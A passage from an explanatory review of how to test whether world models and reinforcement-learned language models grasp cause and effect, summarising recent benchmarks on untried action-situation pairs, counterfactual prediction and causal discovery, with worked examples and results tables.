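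Without prior information about a cube, a policy can't know which one it faces until it touches it, so a bad first move doesn't show whether it understands cause and effect. Recordings of each cube sliding and tipping, like those Jain and colleagues made for their tools, would provide that information. A tester could then see whether the policy pushes the cube with the off-centre weight correctly on the first attempt.

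## Testing learned world models on actions the data never paired with a situation

A policy outputs only an action, so a tester has to infer what it predicts, if anything, from its success. A world model is easier to examine, at least if it is a network that learned to predict rather than one researchers recovered from an agent's choices. The tester can give the network any action in any situation, including actions no sensible policy would take, and compare the predicted result with the real one.

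Testers can look for predictions that show the effect of a familiar action instead of the requested one. For example, suppose a world model is trained on data from a household robot whose owner only ever swept the oak floor. If asked what wet mopping would do to the oak, the model may return a picture of a swept floor.

### How a predictor learns to ignore the action

Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *AnyGoal*, explain this failure with two equations. Let π(a | s) be the behaviour policy and T(s′ | s, a) the true probability of the next state s′. Anyone who watched the states without seeing the actions would find

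T^π(s′ | s) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) π(a | s)

where the sum runs over the actions. This distribution reflects the policy's habits as well as the environment. A world model T̂ receives the action as an input, but where the policy nearly always does the same thing, it can fit the data with

T̂(s′ | s, a) ≈ T^π(s′ | s).

The action a has no influence on the right-hand side, so the model is action-blind.

For example, a robot in a corridor with three positions can step left or right. In the recordings, it always steps right from positions 1 and 2 and left from position 3.

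| Position | Action | Recorded steps | True next position | Action-blind predictor | "One step per action" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | 1,000 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | Left | 0 | 1 (wall) | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | Right | 1,000 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | Left | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | Left | 1,000 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | Right | 0 | 3 (wall) | 2 | 4 |

The action-blind predictor makes no errors on the 3,000 recorded steps and is wrong about all three missing pairs. More recordings of the same policy would not reveal these errors. But if the robot is at position 2 and has to reach position 1, the predictor predicts the same result for both actions, so a planner using it has no basis for choosing to step left.

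A few exceptions in the data help only a little. Suppose the robot steps left from position 2 in 2 per cent of cases. Then T^π(3 | 2) = 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 0 = 0.98, and an action-blind predictor gives position 3 a probability of 0.98 whichever action it receives. When the action is "left", it gives the true result a probability of only 0.02. Training now penalises this mistake on only one step in fifty.

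The predictor in the last column has learned that each action moves the robot one step. It also fits the recordings perfectly and is right about stepping left from position 2, but it predicts that the robot will pass through the walls, which the robot never touched in training. The recordings don't rule out a locked door between positions 2 and 1 either. A tester can reasonably expect a world model to use the action it receives, but needs some reason to think the data reveal walls and doors before expecting correct predictions about them.

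Researchers in offline reinforcement learning call this gap support mismatch and have worked on it for years. A policy that maximises predicted reward tends to favour situation-action pairs missing from the data, because no recorded outcome corrects the model when it overestimates their reward. According to Nam and colleagues, the usual remedies keep the policy close to the recorded actions or make it pessimistic where the model is uncertain. These precautions are sensible, but they work by avoiding untried pairs, so an agent that succeeds with them has not shown that it can predict the outcomes of those pairs.

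In the earlier *Systematic Evaluation of Causal Discovery in Visual Model Based Reinforcement Learning*, Ke, Didolkar and colleagues (2021) built environments whose causal graph can be varied by the number of variables, the density of links and the length of causal chains. They found that building structure and separate modules into a world model can help it learn causal relationships. Their benchmark was not designed to separate an action's effect from the habits of an expert who chose it.

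### New goals made of familiar parts

AnyGoal addresses that problem by changing the goal while keeping the physics the same. Its world models learn from recordings of one task, and the test requires familiar actions in situations where the recorded policy seldom took them.

There are four base tasks and eight variants:

- In TwoRoom, an agent goes from one room to another through a gap. The variant has it follow a triangular route.
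- In Push-T, the agent pushes a T-shaped block onto a target. In the variants it has to avoid the block, place it on the target in the opposite orientation, or push it away from the target.
- In Insert-Peg, an arm puts a peg into a slot. In the variants it moves around the box without touching the peg, or pulls the peg out.
- In Cube, a gripper picks up a cube and carries it. In the variants it moves around without the cube, or grips the cube by opposite edges.

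Nam and colleagues checked each factor separately, such as the agent's position, the block's angle or the action, to make sure that only the combinations were unusual. In each variant, at least 99 per cent of a factor's values had to lie within the training range, at least 95 per cent had to be closer to the training average than the most distant 1 per cent of training values, and at least 95 per cent had to fall where training values were not extremely sparse. They dropped the range check for angles, which have no natural end points. Every factor in every variant passed. They then joined the action and all the state factors into one list of numbers and estimated how common such lists were in training, to measure how far each variant moved into rare combinations.

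The tests covered five world models that work from images. LeWorldModel, the Sensorimotor World Model and DINO-WM predict a compressed representation of the next image, while DriftWorld and IRASim generate video. Three other predictors received the true positions and angles from the simulator, so their errors could not come from misreading images.

A planner then used each model to reach a goal. It proposed 300 action sequences, kept the 30 whose predicted end state was closest to the goal, proposed new sequences similar to those, and repeated this for 30 rounds. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded. The last column shows results for one of the three predictors when given the true state.

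| Task | LeWorldModel | Sensorimotor | DINO-WM | DriftWorld | IRASim | True state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom (training) | 89 | 100 | 100 | 90 | 76 | 100 |
| Triangular route | 81 | 100 | 100 | 73 | 62 | 100 |
| Push-T (training) | 85 | 85 | 74 | 43 | 5 | 93 |
| Avoid the block | 27 | 85 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Opposite orientation | 46 | 32 | 41 | 19 | 4 | 71 |
| Push away from target | 57 | 51 | 42 | 14 | 5 | 81 |
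| Insert-Peg (training) | 27 | 70 | 35 | 63 | 2 | 74 |
| Avoid the peg | 28 | 74 | 37 | 69 | 35 | 92 |
| Pull the peg out | 6 | 24 | 11 | 19 | 9 | 17 |
| Cube (training) | 31 | 73 | 60 | 31 | 11 | 30 |
| Move without the cube | 7 | 75 | 89 | 49 | 6 | 95 |
| Grip by the edges | 27 | 52 | 55 | 35 | 7 | 19 |

Errors in processing the image explain part of the failure. When given the true state, the predictor avoided the block every time, whereas the success rate of LeWorldModel, which works from images, fell from 85 to 27 per cent. Familiar positions in a new combination can produce an image unlike any in training, and the model may then represent the scene incorrectly before it predicts anything.

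But vision can't explain all of the drop in performance. In the four variants that require contact with an object, the predictor given the true state also did worse than on the training task, as did the other two predictors of this kind. In the variants without contact, all three did about as well as before or better. Similarly, in the corridor, a simple rule about movement carries over to new combinations until the robot hits a wall.

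The Sensorimotor World Model is an exception among the models that use images, because it maintained its success rate in all four variants without contact. LeWorldModel has almost the same architecture but did worse in three of them. The main difference is that the Sensorimotor model was also trained to infer the action taken between two successive representations, so it couldn't discard what the action had changed. This suggests that training can reduce action-blindness without solving the problem of contact, since the Sensorimotor model did worse in every variant that required contact. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because LeWorldModel also receives a longer history of images.

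Prediction error was a poor guide to planning success in these tests. For the predictor in the last column, the error over five steps was 476 times as large when the block had to go in the opposite orientation. But it rose only from about 0.000005 on the training task to roughly 0.002, and the planner still succeeded in 71 per cent of attempts. With DriftWorld on the triangular route, the error fell to a hundredth of its former value while planning success dropped from 90 to 73 per cent. A planner needs only one sequence that works, provided the model ranks it above the others, and average error doesn't measure that ranking.

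The success rates in the contact variants may also be lower partly because the tasks are harder. A planner with access to the real simulator would show how much success was possible, and a model trained on the variant's own recordings would show how much the missing combinations reduced success. AnyGoal's comparison includes neither. It also does not establish that the training data determine the effects of every new contact. For example, gripping a cube by its edges involves a form of contact whose effects may not be determined by recordings of ordinary grips.

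Nam and colleagues do prove a condition under which the new combinations are predictable. Suppose the next value of each factor k depends on only a few of the inputs, the training data cover those few inputs together, and the model has learned each of these local rules with an error of at most εₖ. Then

‖T̂(z, a) − T(z, a)‖ ≤ (Σ εₖ²)^½

for any new combination of the state z and action a that meets the condition. If the model's error is at most 3 mm for the agent and 4 mm for the block, its total error is at most 5 mm. Avoiding the block plausibly meets the condition, because the agent's movement in open space doesn't depend on where the block is. The theorem assumes, though, that the model has already found the right local rules and can tell open movement from contact, and recordings of an expert may not be enough for that.

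To test directly for action-blindness, they kept the state fixed, replaced the recorded action with each of nine others, and measured how much the model's internal prediction changed. The prediction changed less in the parts of each environment where the expert's behaviour was most uniform. This fits the explanation, but a small change is correct wherever the action has little effect. Comparing the change in prediction with the true effect of changing the action would show which cases are errors.

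### Unseen pairs of commands in a video generator

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) report evidence that looks more favourable. In *H3-World*, they turned a large video generator into a world model that a user can steer with a keyboard. The system translates each key press into a short text, such as an instruction to walk backwards while the camera pans right. Nine character commands and sixteen camera commands make 135 valid pairs. The gameplay recordings used for training contain 83 of these pairs but not the other 52.

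One strength of the test is that it changes only the command and keeps the first image and random seed the same, so the command must cause any difference between the videos. When given an unseen combination, walking forward while the camera pans and tilts, the model carried out both parts. It did so from a held-out gameplay image and from an image unlike the training data.

This is a new combination of actions, whereas AnyGoal tests familiar actions in new situations. It is also close to the easiest case, because walking and turning the camera barely interfere with each other. The model did not have to plan anything, and the evidence consists of representative examples. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet done a systematic evaluation across combinations, scenes and seeds.

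The 52 pairs are also new only relative to the gameplay recordings. The original generator had learned from a huge collection of videos and could already follow simple camera instructions. When the camera had to pan in a single direction, the original and adapted models separated left from right about equally well, scoring 301.8 and 300.5 on a measure of image motion. When the direction changed halfway, the adapted model followed both halves of a left-then-right instruction, while the original showed no leftward movement. So the gameplay training taught the model when to apply each command more than what the commands do. The results don't show which pairs of movements appeared in the generator's original training videos.

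### Two runs from one saved state

Resani and Shi (2026), in *Do-JEPA*, train a world model on the effect of an action directly. They save the complete state of a simulator, including its random numbers, and run it twice from there, once with an action a and once with a reference action, which is usually to do nothing. Everything else is identical, so the action causes any difference between the two outcomes. If zᵃ and z⁰ are the representations of the outcomes and ẑᵃ and ẑ⁰ are the model's predictions, the effect loss is the average of

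‖(ẑᵃ − ẑ⁰) − (zᵃ − z⁰)‖².

A model that ignores the action predicts the same outcome for both runs, so its predicted effect is always zero. The loss penalises it whenever the action changed the outcome.

The second run also supplies new data, since it shows what a different action does in the same state. To separate the benefit of the loss from that of the data, Resani and Shi trained a control model on the same pairs. The control is trained to predict each run but not the difference between them.

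The first test examines whether a model can identify where an action enters a system. In a synthetic system, four objects form a ring, and each passes motion to the next. An action strikes one of the objects, but its description gives only a rough contact point and doesn't specify which one. Three other variables never respond to actions. They are strongly correlated with actions in training, and the correlation reverses in the test. Some versions of the model have to choose one variable through which the action enters, and internal links then spread the effect to others.

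| Version | Finds the struck object | Error in predicted effect | Error in predicted outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| No entry point, effect loss | Doesn't choose | 0.00035 | 0.0027 |
| One entry point | 0% | 0.011 | 0.0087 |
| One entry point, effect loss | 0% | 0.010 | 0.0086 |
| One entry point, effect loss and first-response loss | 99.95% | 0.00093 | 0.0034 |

The most accurate version has no entry point. Without the first-response loss, which rewards the model for choosing the variable that responds first, the versions that had to choose an entry point picked an irrelevant variable in every test case. The effect loss couldn't correct this, because the internal links can carry an effect from any entry point to the object that really moved. For example, a model could route a blow through a lamp in the corner and still predict correctly where the ball ends up. Adding the first-response loss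 worked, but Resani and Shi also changed a setting that controls how sharply the model chooses, so the loss may not account for all of the improvement.

In this table, the errors hint at which versions had a wrong entry point, since those were less accurate than the version that found the struck object. In a further experiment, the errors gave no hint of whether the learned links were right. An effect spread through a ring of six objects in four stages, and the researchers varied how many stages passed between the observations used to learn the links. When the data included every stage, the model recovered the direct links almost perfectly, scoring 0.999 out of 1. When the data included only the beginning and the end, the score fell to 0.337. The prediction error stayed between 0.0103 and 0.0105 throughout. If two stages pass between observations, a chain from A through B to C looks the same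 as A affecting both B and C directly. The model can predict the outcome equally well with either graph, but the two graphs lead to different predictions of what would happen if someone held B still.

The results from images are more mixed. In Push-T, Resani and Shi started from a trained LeWorldModel and continued training on 10,000 pairs of runs. The version with the effect loss had a 28 per cent lower error in predicted effects than the control. When they broke up the expert's usual sequences by drawing each action separately from the range of the expert's actions, the advantage shrank to 11 per cent and came almost entirely from cases where the block didn't move. Where it did move, the predicted displacement was about 3 per cent worse than the control's.

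The researchers had chosen the actions in the first training set to move towards or away from the block. When they instead trained the model on natural sequences of expert actions, the effect loss reduced the error in the block's predicted displacement by 13.5 per cent on natural sequences and by 5 to 6 per cent on the separately drawn actions. The benefit therefore depends on which interventions the model was trained on, and it transfers only partly to others.

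In CausalWorld's pushing task with heavier blocks and different friction, the effect loss lowered the error in predicted effects by about 20 per cent but raised the error in predicting what actually happened by more than 50 per cent. Both can happen because the predicted effect is the difference between the predictions with and without the push, so any error they share cancels. If the block ends at 12 with the push and at 10 without it, a model that predicts 15 and 13 gets the effect right but both positions wrong by 3.

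This drawback appeared when the model learned from scratch. When the researchers added the effect loss to an already trained model, the ordinary error barely changed, and the error in predicted effects still fell by about 13 per cent under the new physics. In another Push-T experiment, with a fixed visual representation, the full method predicted the block's movement slightly less accurately than its control, with an error of 17.9 pixels against 16.8.

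None of this improved planning. Retraining LeWorldModel on the pairs cut its planning success from 94 to 54 per cent with the effect loss and to 58 per cent without it, so the retraining itself caused most of the drop. A small add-on that left the original predictor unchanged avoided the drop but brought no improvement, with a success rate of 87.7 per cent over 600 attempts, against 87.8 per cent for the original.

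### What would have happened to this mug

Running a simulator twice from the same state gives information that no recording of the real world contains. *WhatIf* (Yang, Sun and Zhao, 2026) distinguishes between what can and can't be learned from recordings. As in Schulte and Poupart's lemma, recordings are enough to determine an action's effect in a situation if they include everything the behaviour policy used to choose the action, and if the policy sometimes took that action in that situation.

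Even complete logs may not show what would have happened in a particular trial if the agent had acted differently. Suppose a robot can push a mug gently or firmly, and each kind of push spills the coffee in 10 per cent of trials. The same unsteady mugs might spill either way, or some mugs might spill only with a gentle push and others only with a firm one. Switching from gentle to firm would cause a spill that the gentle push would have avoided in 0 per cent of trials in the first case and 10 per cent in the second, but the logs would look the same because each mug is pushed only once. An agent doesn't need to know which case it is in to minimise the average number of spills, but it does to predict whether a firm push would have spilled a particular mug that it pushed gently.

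A counterfactual world model tries to predict how a recorded outcome would have differed if the agent had taken another action and the chance events had stayed the same. *WhatIf* proposes a robot model that infers hidden properties such as mass and friction from what happened, then predicts which objects the alternative action would touch. The paper describes experiments to test the model but reports no results.

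Kim, Abbasov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Look Back* that a counterfactual model doesn't have to predict chance events. To estimate whether closing a window yesterday would have kept the room warm, the household robot can use yesterday's actual weather instead of forecasting it. They prove that a counterfactual model trained on N pairs of transitions with shared chance events has an expected error of at most (1 + log |Ω|) / N, provided that one of the |Ω| candidate models is correct. With a million candidates and 1,000 pairs, the bound is about 0.015. An ordinary world model also has to learn how the chance events are distributed, which can require far more data. They found that counterfactual models were easier to learn and led to better policies in environments that are harder to predict than the effects of the agent's actions.

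The bound averages over the situations and actions in the training distribution. Comparing outcomes under the same weather removes noise from an estimate, but it doesn't show what happens when the robot opens a window that nobody has opened.

### When a planner can rely on the predictions

In *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions*, Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026) measured how much worse a planner's decisions become when the training data lack some actions in some situations. Their tasks included pushing blocks and controlling a robot arm. The behaviour policy that produced the recordings had a default action, and the researchers controlled how often it did something else. They scaled regret so that the best available action scores 0 and a random one averages 1. With a standard world model, average regret was 0.13 when 25 per cent of the recordings departed from the default,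 0.26 at 5 per cent and 0.69 at 0.5 per cent.

They also developed a test for whether to trust the model, which compares the planner with the alternative of always taking some fixed action b:

Certificate = predicted advantage over b − model error × difference in support.

The support term divides how often a policy takes an action by how often the behaviour policy took it. If the planner always chooses an action that appears in 1 of 200 similar recordings, the ratio is 200. Suppose the predicted advantage is 0.3 and the model error is 0.05. With a difference in support of 4, the certificate is 0.3 − 0.05 × 4 = 0.1, so the planner's choice still looks better after allowing for error. With a difference of 10, the certificate is 0.3 − 0.05 × 10 = −0.2, so the predicted advantage may be due to model error.

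On a simulated block-pushing task, the decisions that passed a version of this test had an average regret of 0.06, compared with 0.38 for the rest. Selecting the same number of decisions by a standard measure of video quality reversed the result, with a regret of 0.49 for the selected decisions and 0.26 for the rest. Sharp, realistic video is therefore poor evidence that a world model correctly predicts what an action does.

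More computation didn't make up for missing data. When 5 per cent of recordings were off the default, scoring 128 candidate actions instead of 16 cut the standard model's regret from 0.45 to 0.30, but at 0.5 per cent, regret stayed at about 0.75. Giving rare recordings more weight in training also helped at 5 per cent but, on this task, not at 0.5 per cent.

### Support, swaps, effects and plans

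A tester who wants to know whether a world model can predict an untried pairing of action and situation can proceed in four steps.

1. Check the support. Count how often the training data contain the action in similar situations, and not just how often they contain each separately. Then ask whether the data and reasonable assumptions settle the effect. A hidden cause can defeat a check on recorded values, as in the example of the two levers. Where the effect isn't settled, test only whether the model reports uncertainty.

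2. Swap the action. Keep the situation and random seed fixed, enter several actions, and see whether the prediction changes. Include actions that really make no difference, so that a model can't pass by changing its answer every time. Run two baselines alongside it: an action-blind predictor that returns the usual outcome for the situation, and a rule that gives each action the same average effect everywhere.

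3. Compare the effects. In a simulator, run both actions from one saved state and measure the error in the predicted difference, as well as the ordinary prediction error. Outside a simulator, compare averages over many randomised trials. Report the cases in which something moved separately, because a model that always predicts "no effect" does well when most actions miss the object. Also make sure that the way of choosing test cases doesn't give away the answer. In the first version of their CausalWorld test, Resani and Shi found that a classifier could often guess whether the block would move from how they had selected the case, and they had to rebuild the benchmark.

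4. Plan with the model. Choose goals that require the rarely recorded action, and give the same goals to a planner that uses the real simulator, to show how much success is possible. If the model fails for lack of support, collect data where it is missing. On the simulated block-pushing task, 300 new recordings chosen this way reduced regret from 0.73 to 0.29, while 300 more from the original behaviour policy reduced it only to 0.38. The newly recorded actions then count as trained interventions, so a further test of novelty needs different ones.

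## Testing language models trained by reinforcement learning

A language model learns to predict text, and it can answer questions about interventions it cannot carry out. If someone asks whether opening a window in January will warm the room, the model will probably answer no. Its training text contains many descriptions of what happens when people open windows.

Tests of language models trained by reinforcement learning need to separate two abilities. One is computing the effect of an intervention when the question supplies the causal model, as with the exercise table, where we had all the shares and knew the role of age. The other is finding the causal model by choosing experiments and working out from the results what affects what. Researchers have used reinforcement learning to train language models to compute effects, and have measured how far the training carries over to new questions.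 The studies of discovery described below only tested finished models. The developers of those models also use reinforcement learning, but we can't tell from these tests what it contributed.

### Recited facts and made-up systems

Zečević and colleagues argued in 2023 that language models are "causal parrots", which repeat causal facts from their training text without inferring anything. The answer about the window fits that description. *CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that has to say how temperature affects the resonance frequency of a crystal. The model could recall the answer from an encyclopedia, if someone has already written it down, or it could change the temperature of some crystals and measure them.

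The test therefore draws a new causal model at random for each episode. Temperature may raise the frequency in one episode and have no effect on it in the next. No text describes the relationships in a given episode, so a language model that relies on facts about real crystals will be right only by luck. Other tests also give the variables meaningless names such as v8.

A model can't recite facts about a randomly generated system, but it may have learned from textbooks how to compute the effect of an intervention. This doesn't count against its answer, since a student who applies a remembered formula to a new problem has still worked out the result. A more serious worry is that a model trained on thousands of systems from one generator may learn patterns specific to that generator, as the agents of Dasgupta and colleagues could have learned the fixed order of their variables. A tester can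 check for this by using systems from a different generator.

### Computing an effect from a supplied model

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a language model on questions whose answers a program can check. The model writes out its working and an answer, and the program checks the answer. The text is the model's action, and the result of the check is its reward. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed*, used this method on questions about causal systems, with the reward

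r = 0.8 × (1 if the answer is right, 0 if not) + 0.2 × (format score from 0 to 1).

An answer is right if its probabilities match the correct ones to about two decimal places. The model makes 32 attempts at each question, and training makes the attempts that score above the group's average more likely.

Each question describes ten variables that can be 0 or 1, and gives the full graph and all the probabilities. One of the sample systems includes these figures:

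| | v4 = 0 | v4 = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of this value of v4 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Chance that v9 = 1 | 0.05 | 0.58 |
| Chance that v3 = 0 when v9 = 1 | 0.70 | 0.77 |

Here v4 affects both v9 and v3, and v9 also affects v3. Suppose the question is how likely v3 = 0 would be if somebody set v9 to 1. Setting v9 doesn't change v4, so

P(v3 = 0 | do(v9 = 1)) = 0.51 × 0.70 + 0.49 × 0.77 = 0.73.

If somebody only sees that v9 is 1, the probability that v4 is also 1 is 0.49 × 0.58 / (0.51 × 0.05 + 0.49 × 0.58) = 0.92. The answer is then 0.08 × 0.70 + 0.92 × 0.77 = 0.76. A model that answers 0.76 when asked about the intervention gets 0.2 for its format and nothing for accuracy.

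Lu and colleagues wrote questions at three levels: association (seeing a value), intervention (setting one) and counterfactual (how an observed case would have turned out under a different setting). They trained three sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct by reinforcement learning, each on 8,000 questions from a single level, and tested them on systems that were not in training. For comparison, they also trained models by supervised fine-tuning to reproduce the correct answers, and these models answered without showing any working.

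The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the training and test questions came from the same level. Sizes are in billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network.

| Size and training | Intervention | Association | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, before training | 16.5 | 7.2 | 3.7 |
| 3, reinforcement learning | 50.0 | 26.3 | 7.0 |
| 3, supervised | 56.4 | 36.0 | 10.7 |
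| 7, before training | 51.0 | 18.6 | 7.3 |
| 7, reinforcement learning | 90.4 | 57.4 | 13.6 |
| 7, supervised | 58.2 | 40.4 | 15.3 |
| 32, before training | 89.4 | 58.7 | 11.0 |
| 32, reinforcement learning | 97.4 | 78.0 | 16.4 |
| 32, supervised | 69.8 | 48.0 | 18.1 |

In models with 7 billion parameters or more, reinforcement learning was clearly better than supervised fine-tuning on intervention and association questions, especially the more complex ones. When an intervention question involved only one or two relevant variables, both 7-billion-parameter models got about 99 per cent right. With three or four, the model trained by reinforcement learning scored 92 per cent and the fine-tuned model 13 per cent. But only the models trained by reinforcement learning wrote out their working, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method. Before either kind of training,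 the 32-billion-parameter model that wrote out its working scored 89.4 per cent, well above the 69.8 per cent of the fine-tuned model that didn't.

Training on one level of question also improved scores on another. A 7-billion-parameter model trained only on association questions got 87.5 per cent of intervention questions right, up from 51.0 per cent, and a 32-billion-parameter model went from 89.4 to 97.5 per cent. So reinforcement learning can improve answers about interventions even if no training question mentions one. However, association questions are harder in this test, because they require the model to update the probabilities of earlier variables and then add up the cases, while intervention questions mostly require only the adding up. A model trained on association questions has therefore practised most of the arithmetic that intervention questions need. Answering them also requires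 treating a variable that has been set as no longer affected by its causes, and the scores before training suggest that the larger models could already do this.

Lu and colleagues conclude that the gains depend on how competent the model is before training. After training, the 3-billion-parameter model mostly stopped working through the sums and wrote down only an answer. On counterfactual questions, no model of any size tried the standard method, which links a copy of the system to the original, and explaining the method in the prompt didn't help. A general weakness of learning from checked answers is that the model must already get some of them right. If a model gets a question right once in 1,000 attempts, a group of 32 attempts has only about a 3 per cent chance of containing a right answer. In all the other groups, every attempt is wrong, so accuracy can't be used to favour one over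 another.

High accuracy on intervention questions also doesn't measure how well a model distinguishes setting a variable from observing it, because some questions have the same answer either way. In the sample question that Lu and colleagues print, v8 is set to 1 and the model has to give the distribution of v6. The probability that v6 = 0 is 0.51 to two decimal places whether v8 is set to 1 or observed to be 1. Their main results leave out questions where the intervention has no measurable effect, which keeps the sample question but removes some of the questions that best test the distinction. For example, in the same system, v4 affects both v8 and v9, but v8 has no effect on v9. Observing v8 = 1 raises the probability that v9 = 0 from 0.69 to 0.75, while setting v8 leaves it at 0.69. Testers should separately score the questions for which setting and observing give different answers. Some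 indirect evidence suggests that training would improve the models on these questions. Another language model reviewed samples of the working and found fewer reasoning errors after training, and the errors it looked for included treating an intervention as an observation.

### From code to a catering bill

In *Executable Counterfactuals*, Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues (2025) gave models a short computer program with a visible input x and a hidden input r. The model is given the code and the output for one value of x, and has to predict what the output would have been for another value of x with r unchanged. To do this, it has to infer r from the first output and then work through the code with the new x.

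Sometimes several values of r fit the observed output. For example, a program might multiply x by r, an integer from 1 to 4, and return the remainder after division by 4. If x = 2 gave 2, then r is 1 or 3, so x = 1 would have given 1 or 3. The counterfactual is not identifiable, and the model must list both answers to score an exact match.

They trained Qwen2.5-Instruct models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on programs made of simple if-else rules, then tested them on other kinds of program. Their supervised models learned from worked solutions written by a stronger model, so here both training methods produced models that reason in writing. The table shows the percentage of exact matches for the 7-billion-parameter model and for two models they tested but did not train.

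| Model | Simple if-else | Longer if-else | Three hidden inputs | While loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion, before training | 13.9 | 28.2 | 17.9 | 3.3 |
| 7 billion, supervised | 59.0 | 41.7 | 23.3 | 2.1 |
| 7 billion, reinforcement learning | 67.8 | 58.3 | 36.3 | 8.1 |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 20.3 | 32.8 | 37.0 | 9.0 |
| o4-mini | 76.2 | 90.2 | 42.3 | 74.4 |

Reinforcement learning brought the 7-billion-parameter model to about the level of a model ten times its size on the two least familiar kinds of program. It still failed more than nine times in ten on while loops, which repeat a step until some condition no longer holds. Vashishtha and colleagues attribute many of the remaining errors to calculation, because the trained models usually followed the right plan, according to another language model's ratings of their working. The smallest model again fits the pattern of initial competence.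 It started at 5.3 per cent on simple if-else programs and reached 20.2 per cent with reinforcement learning, compared with 44.4 per cent with supervised training.

The test furthest from the training tasks used word problems. In one, Ravi orders six catering trays at $68 each, with a 14 per cent discount on that price and an unknown service fee per tray, and the total is $353.88. The task is to work out what 11 trays would have cost.

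Six trays come to 6 × 68 × 0.86 = $350.88 after the discount, so the fees add up to $3, or 50 cents a tray. Eleven trays would have cost 11 × 68 × 0.86 + 11 × 0.50 = $648.78.

Before training, the smallest of the three models solved 9 per cent of such problems, the middle one 22 per cent and the largest 39 per cent. Reinforcement learning on code improved all three, although the training contained no word problems. Supervised training on code did not transfer to the word problems. Bigger models, which Vashishtha and colleagues tested but did not train, also had difficulty with them. GPT-4o solved 68.6 per cent of the problems, but 93.1 per cent when the problem stated the fee.

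The transfer from code to bills suggests that the models learned a general strategy of working out the hidden quantity first and then holding it fixed. But the problem includes a description of how the fee works. The bill for six trays would also fit a flat fee of $3 per order, in which case 11 trays would have cost $646.28. A model that had seen only that bill could not work out which price to expect without placing another order.

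### Finding the mechanism by experiment

In CausaLab, Yang and colleagues test whether a language model can find out such things through its own experiments. Lampinen and colleagues had already shown that a language model could learn from worked examples in text how to experiment, but Yang and colleagues also examine what the model infers about the system from its experiments.

Each episode takes place in a simulated laboratory, where a hidden causal model links the properties of crystals, such as temperature and pressure, to their resonance frequency. The agent gets a few earlier measurements and can experiment on one crystal. It must then predict the frequency of a second crystal, whose other properties it can see. At every step, it also writes down its hypothesized links and its equation for the frequency. The interventions are soft, since the agent changes only a property's baseline.

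Yang and colleagues score the predicted frequency and the recovered graph separately. They score the graph with F1, which combines the share of the agent's links that are correct with the share of the true links that the agent found. A perfect graph has an F1 of 1. If the agent draws six links, three of them correct, and the true graph has nine, the two shares are 1/2 and 1/3, and F1 is 2 × (1/2 × 1/3) / (1/2 + 1/3) = 0.4.

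The two scores often diverged. On systems with six variables, GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort predicted the frequency correctly in 92 per cent of episodes when it could only observe, but its F1 was 0.47. When it could both observe and experiment, accuracy fell to 80 per cent and F1 rose to 0.80. When Yang and colleagues replaced linear effects with quadratic ones in systems of four variables, the accuracy of the smaller GPT-5-mini fell from 48 to 24 per cent, although it became better at identifying which variables had no causes in the system. It had more trouble with the numbers in the equation.

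An agent can predict the frequency without knowing the whole graph because it can see the second crystal's other properties. Suppose frequency = 20 + 2 × temperature + conductivity, and each extra degree also raises conductivity by 3. An agent that knows only the frequency equation can calculate the frequency exactly from the two properties. But if somebody warms the crystal by 10 degrees, this agent will expect the frequency to rise by 20, when it will rise by 20 + 30 = 50. CausaLab's final question doesn't involve an intervention, so an accuracy of 92 per cent is little evidence of how well the agent would predict the effects of one. A tester could easily add a question about the effect of changing the second crystal.

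The agents also did poorly when they could run experiments but had no earlier measurements to suggest what to try. When Yang and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini a well-chosen series of experimental results instead of letting it choose its own experiments, its accuracy on four variables rose from 48 to 90 per cent, but its graphs got worse.

Many runs failed because the agent stopped too soon. Successful and failed runs both left about half of the allowed experiments unused, and the failed runs usually ended with an equation that contradicted the agent's data. When Yang and colleagues made GPT-5-mini check its hypothesis against the data before answering, accuracy on four variables rose from 48 to 60 per cent.

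The results were worse in the second test of discovery. *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (Deb, Shah and Krishnan, 2026) compared language models with a classical algorithm on 48 random linear systems of four to seven variables. Each agent received 15 to 50 noisy observations and could make a small number of hard interventions, at most two more than the minimum needed to determine the direction of every link, before submitting a graph.

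The classical method, PC, removes the link between two variables if they are unrelated once other variables are held fixed, then infers the direction of some of the remaining links from their pattern. Deb and colleagues added a simple rule for experiments, which sets the variable with the most undirected links to a high value and draws arrows from it to the neighbours that change. As a baseline, they also scored random graphs drawn without looking at the data. The figures are percentages, except in the last column, which gives the average number of wrong links.

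| Method | F1, observing only | F1, with interventions | Share of its arrows that are right | Share of true arrows found | Wrong links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PC, with the rule for experiments | 13.6 | 42.7 | 66.9 | 32.8 | 4.79 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.1 | 31.7 | 35.0 | 29.6 | 7.25 |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.6 | 22.9 | 36.3 | 19.3 | 9.27 |
| Random graphs | – | 23.6 | 35.0 | 25.0 | 8.18 |

GPT-5.4 did no better than the random graphs, and Sonnet's arrows were right no more often than random ones, although Sonnet had a higher F1. Neither model benefited from being able to intervene. Interventions tripled the classical method's score, but Sonnet did slightly worse with them and GPT-5.4's score stayed the same. Deb and colleagues tried giving the models tools for calculating correlations and testing whether variables were related. The models then ran more tests and fewer experiments, and their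 graphs did not improve.

The test was harsh in some respects. The models had to read tables of noisy numbers and could not run their own code, which agents in ordinary use can often do. The score from random guessing is high because the graphs contain so many links. Deb and colleagues estimate that sparser graphs would lower it to about 17 per cent, and they present their results more as a check on the benchmark than as an assessment of language models.

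Stronger models have appeared since, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra, so none of these scores should be taken as the current limit.

### Writing the rules down as a program

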